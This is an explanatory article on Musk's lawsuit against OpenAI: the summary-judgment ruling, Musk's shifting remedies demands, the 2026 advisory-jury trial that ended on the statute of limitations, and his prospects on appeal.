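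OpenAI's restructuring also changed what a court could undo. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, dropping the planned conversion that Musk had asked the judge to block. On October 28, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft 27 percent. After that, a court could only unwind a completed deal.

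### Why the case went to a jury

OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment on October 17, 2025. A judge can grant such a motion only if no important fact is in dispute, and must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the other side.

OpenAI first argued that Musk could not enforce a trust over money he had given to intermediaries. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 federal appeals ruling that a donor could not sue his donor-advised fund over excessive fees. It also argued that no trust existed, because its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no donations with special restrictions, and Musk had access to them and never objected.

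Against the fraud claim, OpenAI argued that Musk could not claim to have relied on a promise he did not believe, citing his testimony that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". Against the unjust enrichment claim, it said he had never expected anything in return for his gifts. It also argued that every claim except breach of trust was filed years too late.

Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing on January 7, 2026, that there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). She denied the motion in writing on January 15.

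She distinguished *Pinkert* because its plaintiff was suing his own fund over fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received the money, alleging that it had ignored his terms. Whether he had attached any terms was a disputed fact for a jury to decide. On fraud, the main evidence in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* was Brockman's private notes, which Musk called a diary.

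In September 2017, during the fight over control, Brockman had written that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His notes from November 6 were worse for OpenAI. They concern a meeting at which he and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to raise money for the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", adding:

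> if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie.

He used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public mission. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Days later, he wrote under the heading "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making ...".

Brockman's notes are damaging, but they fall short of a confession, and they record his thoughts rather than Altman's. The judge wrote only that they "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, and they could also be read as Brockman trying to avoid a promise he might break. The most incriminating lines came more than six weeks after the September assurances, so they are better evidence about what Brockman told Musk afterward than about the assurances themselves.

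Musk's testimony on reliance was mixed. He had been suspicious in 2017, but he also said he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would remain an open-source nonprofit, and he paid its rent until 2020. The judge left the jury to resolve that conflict and to decide by what date he should have discovered any fraud.

Microsoft won on unjust enrichment because Musk had never given it anything directly, but it remained in the case. The judge found "considerable evidence" that it might have knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in March 2018, after seeing Altman's plans for a commercial venture, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In 2022, OpenAI told Microsoft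 that one aim of a planned restructuring was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

Microsoft answered that no witness had described anyone telling Microsoft about duties to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to a third party. The judge thought this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not defeat it. Scott's email shows that he wondered about the donors, but not that he knew OpenAI owed them a legal duty.

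### What Musk asked for

On January 16, 2026, the day after the ruling, Musk's lawyers told the court what he wanted: disgorgement, meaning that the defendants should hand over their wrongful gains, with the money going to Musk himself. His expert, Paul Wazzan, had estimated OpenAI's part of those gains in three steps:

1. Take the current value of OpenAI's for-profit business.
2. Multiply it by the nonprofit's share of that business.
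3. Multiply the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, and 26 percent of that is $130 billion. If half of the nonprofit's value came from Musk, he would receive $65 billion. The third step affects the result most and is the hardest to measure, because it involves crediting Musk with growth that came long after he left.

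Musk's lawyers put the total at between $79 billion and $134 billion. OpenAI accounted for $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion of that, and Microsoft for the rest. The top of the combined range is about 3,500 times the $38 million in cash that Musk gave. Some coverage of the trial put his demand at $150 billion, which appears to be the same claim. Wazzan's method starts from OpenAI's current value, so a rising valuation may explain the difference.

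The demand was also hard to reconcile with the rest of Musk's case. He accused OpenAI's leaders of taking a charity's assets for private gain, but asked that the charity pay him tens of billions of dollars. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Wazzan about this, he agreed that some of the nonprofit's economic interests "would transfer to Musk".

On April 7, less than three weeks before trial, Musk changed his request. He now wanted all the gains, including Microsoft's, to go to the OpenAI nonprofit. He also asked the court to:

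- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- unwind the October 2025 restructuring;
- order OpenAI to honor its original charter commitments, with the court supervising its future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of his case from the start.

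OpenAI (2026) called the change a "legal ambush" in a response filed three days later. At a conference on March 13, the judge had asked whether Musk was seeking any other kind of remedy, and his lawyer had not said he was. The judge had since made rulings on that basis. Wazzan had calculated gains for only one of the OpenAI defendants, the nonprofit, so there was no estimate of what Altman or Brockman should pay. OpenAI also argued that recovering money for the nonprofit amounted to suing on its behalf, which the judge had already ruled Musk could not do.

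The complaint about timing is the strongest of these. The argument about standing is weaker because a donor who enforces a charitable trust would normally expect the money to go back to the charity. On that point, Musk's April request fit his legal theory better than his January one.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman. Under California law, only a fellow director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these. The attorney general had brought the suit in both of the cases his lawyers cited.

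On unwinding the restructuring, OpenAI noted that Musk had known of the plan in September 2025 and had not tried to stop it. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings, not this one. In March, another of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, had tried to keep the attorneys general's review of the deal out of the trial, telling the judge that it had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Four weeks later, Musk's lawyers described unwinding the deal as the most fundamental relief he sought.

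## The trial, the verdict and the appeal

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, with three claims left. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) of breach of charitable trust. He accused the same three, plus the business, OpenAI Group PBC, of unjust enrichment. His only claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

Nine jurors sat as an advisory jury, so their findings did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, though she said she would probably follow them. The jury was advisory because Musk was asking for court orders and the return of gains, and federal courts generally leave remedies of that kind to the judge. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that she split the trial into two phases shortly before it began, after indicating earlier that she would not. The jury would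 hear the evidence on liability, and she would decide any remedies alone.

### What the gifts were for

Musk testified first. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes a 2015 text exchange that his lawyers relied on. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it "widely to humanity".

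This exchange is better evidence than most of the emails Musk had shown the judge in 2025, because it links his money to the lab's direction at the time Altman was asking for it. But Musk asked for a discussion and set no terms, and Altman's reply described the whole organization, not a particular use for the money.

That distinction mattered because, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that only a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust. Her example, a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, was close to the Restatement's. Musk said his specific purpose was safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and enrich nobody.

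The hospital example doesn't settle this, because a hospital does many things and a donor who names one disease has clearly narrowed the gift. OpenAI did only one thing in 2016, so a donor who wanted to fund safe AI for the public would have made the same payment as one who just wanted to support OpenAI.

The defendants added that OpenAI had spent Musk's money years before he sued. Microsoft's lawyers said the company had checked before investing and found no special conditions on his gifts.

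### Money and motive

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Molo's best material was Brockman's journal, the private notes that had helped send the case to trial. Molo pressed Brockman about having called it "morally bankrupt" in one entry to start a for-profit without Musk. Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but in 2017 he had also written about how to make $1 billion. His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever's is worth about $7 billion.

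Brockman's journal is good evidence that he hoped to get rich, but much weaker evidence that the charity lost anything as a result. The defense concentrated on the question of loss. OpenAI's lawyers asked how anyone could have stolen a charity and left it with a stake in the business worth roughly $200 billion. That stake makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world.

A charity can be rich and still have lost control of its work. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out that the boards of the nonprofit and the business are now identical except for one person, so the nonprofit is unlikely ever to overrule the business.

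Altman's finances were another problem because, while running both the nonprofit and the business, he owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in other companies, including Helion Energy and Cerebras, that later signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Molo also spent hours on the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023, trying to show that Altman was dishonest and that Microsoft had helped him get his job back.

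OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk just as hard. Altman and Brockman repeated OpenAI's account of the 2017 fight over control. They said Musk had left the lab for dead and sued only after it had succeeded and he had founded a competitor. Jurors also heard that Musk had called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting, after the researcher warned him that racing to build AGI could be unsafe. Much of this concerned the witnesses' credibility and had little to do with whether a trust existed.

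Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI almost entirely out of the trial. She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who testified as an expert, use the word "extinction", because she thought it would prejudice the jury. When jurors asked about AI safety, she refused to let the lawyers respond. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk said OpenAI's for-profit structure was unsafe while he was building his own for-profit AI company. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

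Her ruling kept the jury focused on the legal questions, but it probably weakened Musk's case somewhat. He claimed his gifts were meant to support *safe* AI, so evidence that OpenAI had become careless could have helped him show a breach.

### What Musk knew, and when

Musk testified that he understood what had happened only in late 2022, when he heard about Microsoft's coming $10 billion investment. According to FindLaw, he reasoned that Microsoft would not put in so much unless it expected a large return, so OpenAI must be operating as a for-profit business. Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not seemed a problem to him. He said the defendants "looted the museum" with the third, in January 2023, which Molo called a "horse of a different color".

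The third deal was much larger, and Musk's lawyers said it also removed the limit on investors' profits. It actually set a new limit, but one that grows by 20 percent a year and so soon has little effect. The gaps the judge had found in what Altman told Musk about the capped-profit company also helped Musk. Musk knew in 2019 that a for-profit existed, but it is less clear that he knew what it had taken over.

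The defense had the better documents, though. Altman had sent Musk drafts of the capped-profit plan before announcing it, and Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited Musk's September 2020 post saying that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. That post is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that the first deal hadn't bothered him. His August 2024 complaint is also awkward for him because it presented the for-profit companies as tools of a fraud that began years earlier.

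Musk also had close contacts at OpenAI. Zilis, who testified at the trial, was his adviser and is the mother of four of his children. She had kept him informed during the founders' talks and later sat on OpenAI's board. These ties make it hard for Musk to claim that he couldn't have found out more.

Local News Matters observed that the defendants also had an awkward case to make. They had to argue that Musk had known for years that he could sue them, and also that they had done nothing he could sue them for. The two arguments are compatible, since a claim can be both late and unfounded, but making both meant that OpenAI's lawyers kept drawing attention to events they also had to describe as harmless.

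Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Microsoft argued that it had taken a big risk on OpenAI and supplied the computing power that made OpenAI valuable.

### How the time limit worked

A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to sue. Some reports of the verdict gave a single limit of three years, but the jury instructions set a shorter one for unjust enrichment:

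| Claim | Date Musk sued | Time limit | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

Musk sued too late if he knew, or should have known, before the cutoff date that he had a claim. The trust claim, like the claim against Microsoft, first appeared in the November complaint, but under federal rules a new claim against an existing defendant can be dated from the original filing if it concerns the same events.

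The time limit for a lawsuit normally starts to run when the wrong is complete and the victim could first sue. California's discovery rule delays the start for a victim who doesn't know about the wrong. A plaintiff who relies on the rule must show when and how he found out, and that he could not have found out sooner through reasonable inquiry. The time starts to run once he has a reasonable suspicion that someone has wronged him, even if he lacks proof and most of the details, because he then has a duty to investigate.

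The creation of the capped-profit company, the first two Microsoft deals and Musk's post about Microsoft all came before the earliest cutoff date. Musk therefore had to rely on the 2023 deal. He could argue that it was itself the breach, so the limitations period could not have started earlier, or that it was the first event to reveal the breach. His lawyers argued both, but the two arguments weaken each other. If the 2023 deal completed something that began in 2019, then the earlier steps look like warnings that he ignored.

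### The verdict

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of May 18 and finished in less than two hours. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers started the hearing on remedies. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when a court official handed the judge a note at 10:23, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

The jurors were unanimous and answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they ticked "yes" to whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the other six. The form does not record which event should have alerted Musk, or in what year.

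So the jury never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether anyone breached it or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly summarized the verdict as a finding that the defendants "did not breach" the trust. The jurors also skipped two other defenses: laches, which bars a claim if the plaintiff's unreasonable delay harmed the defendant, and "unclean hands", which bars a claim if the plaintiff behaved badly in the matter he is suing over. OpenAI based its unclean hands defense on Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

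The claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing depended on the claim against OpenAI. Under the verdict form, it failed once the jury found that Musk had brought the main claim too late. The jurors did not decide whether he had sued Microsoft in time, although some coverage reported that they had decided this in Microsoft's favor.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed all three claims from the bench. She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and promised a brief written ruling. Her decision was consistent with her two earlier refusals to dismiss the case over timing, because it became her job to choose between two plausible accounts of the facts only after the trial.

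Each side described the verdict in its own favor. Molo called the time limit "technical". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was "substantive" and showed that Musk had been saving his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The jury did reject Musk's account of when he should have known, but it made no finding about his motives or about Savitt's further claim that OpenAI is still a "mission-driven organization". James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, wrote that "the whole thing ended on a calendar" and that, although OpenAI won, the worst documents about its governance are now permanently public.

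### The appeal

Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities". The verdict sets no such precedent, because a trial court's rulings don't bind other courts and this one concerned only the time limit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported only that he planned to appeal, despite its headline.

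Musk may not be able to appeal immediately. Federal appeals courts normally wait until the trial court has finished the whole case, and phase two, which includes Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, is still open. A judge can allow an earlier appeal by entering a final judgment on some of the claims, and Molo said he expected to ask for one. It is unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers has entered that judgment or whether Musk has filed his appeal.

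On July 1 she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and all other claims still awaiting final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's position in those talks is not strong. The judge has remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, 2026). In separate litigation, Musk's AI company has asked the Ninth Circuit to revive a trade-secrets suit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). It has also pursued an antitrust suit in Texas over ChatGPT's place in Apple's devices (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

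The main obstacle to reversal is that the jury and the judge decided a question of fact. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only when it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake, and this judge had heard 11 days of testimony and read Musk's 2020 post. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge hinted at this difficulty after the verdict.

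Musk would do better to attack the law the judge applied, which the Ninth Circuit would review afresh. California courts accept that when someone breaks a continuing duty several times, each breach can start its own limitations period. If the 2023 deal was a new breach, Musk could not have known about it in 2020. OpenAI would probably reply that he was complaining about a single change, from charity to business, which it made openly in 2019 and which later investments only enlarged. The jury also found against Musk after hearing Molo argue that the 2023 deal was different in kind.

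The advisory jury gives Musk another argument on appeal. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would have to review the judge's own findings, which federal rules require her to state. If her brief ruling only cites the jury's answer, Musk can argue that she never explained when he should have known. But appeals courts usually respond to thin findings by asking the judge for fuller ones, and she has already said that she found the evidence substantial, so the verdict will probably survive.

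### Donors as enforcers

Gonzalez Rogers had let Musk sue partly so that charitable trusts would not go unenforced. The trial exposed a weakness in relying on donors to enforce them. The time limit depended on what Musk knew, and because he sued too late, the claim ended without a decision on whether the public had lost anything.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly calls a verdict on the statute of limitations "a statement about timing, not purpose". It says OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder", although the nonprofit formally controls the business.

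Timing is also a practical problem for donors, because a charity can change gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change will have little evidence of a breach. Brockman's journal, for example, came out only because Musk sued. A donor who waits for better evidence may find that the time limit for suing began with the early signs. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, and Musk's delay does not count against the state. But Attorney General Rob Bonta had declined to join Musk's case, and in October 2025 he approved the restructuring that Musk wanted the court to undo.
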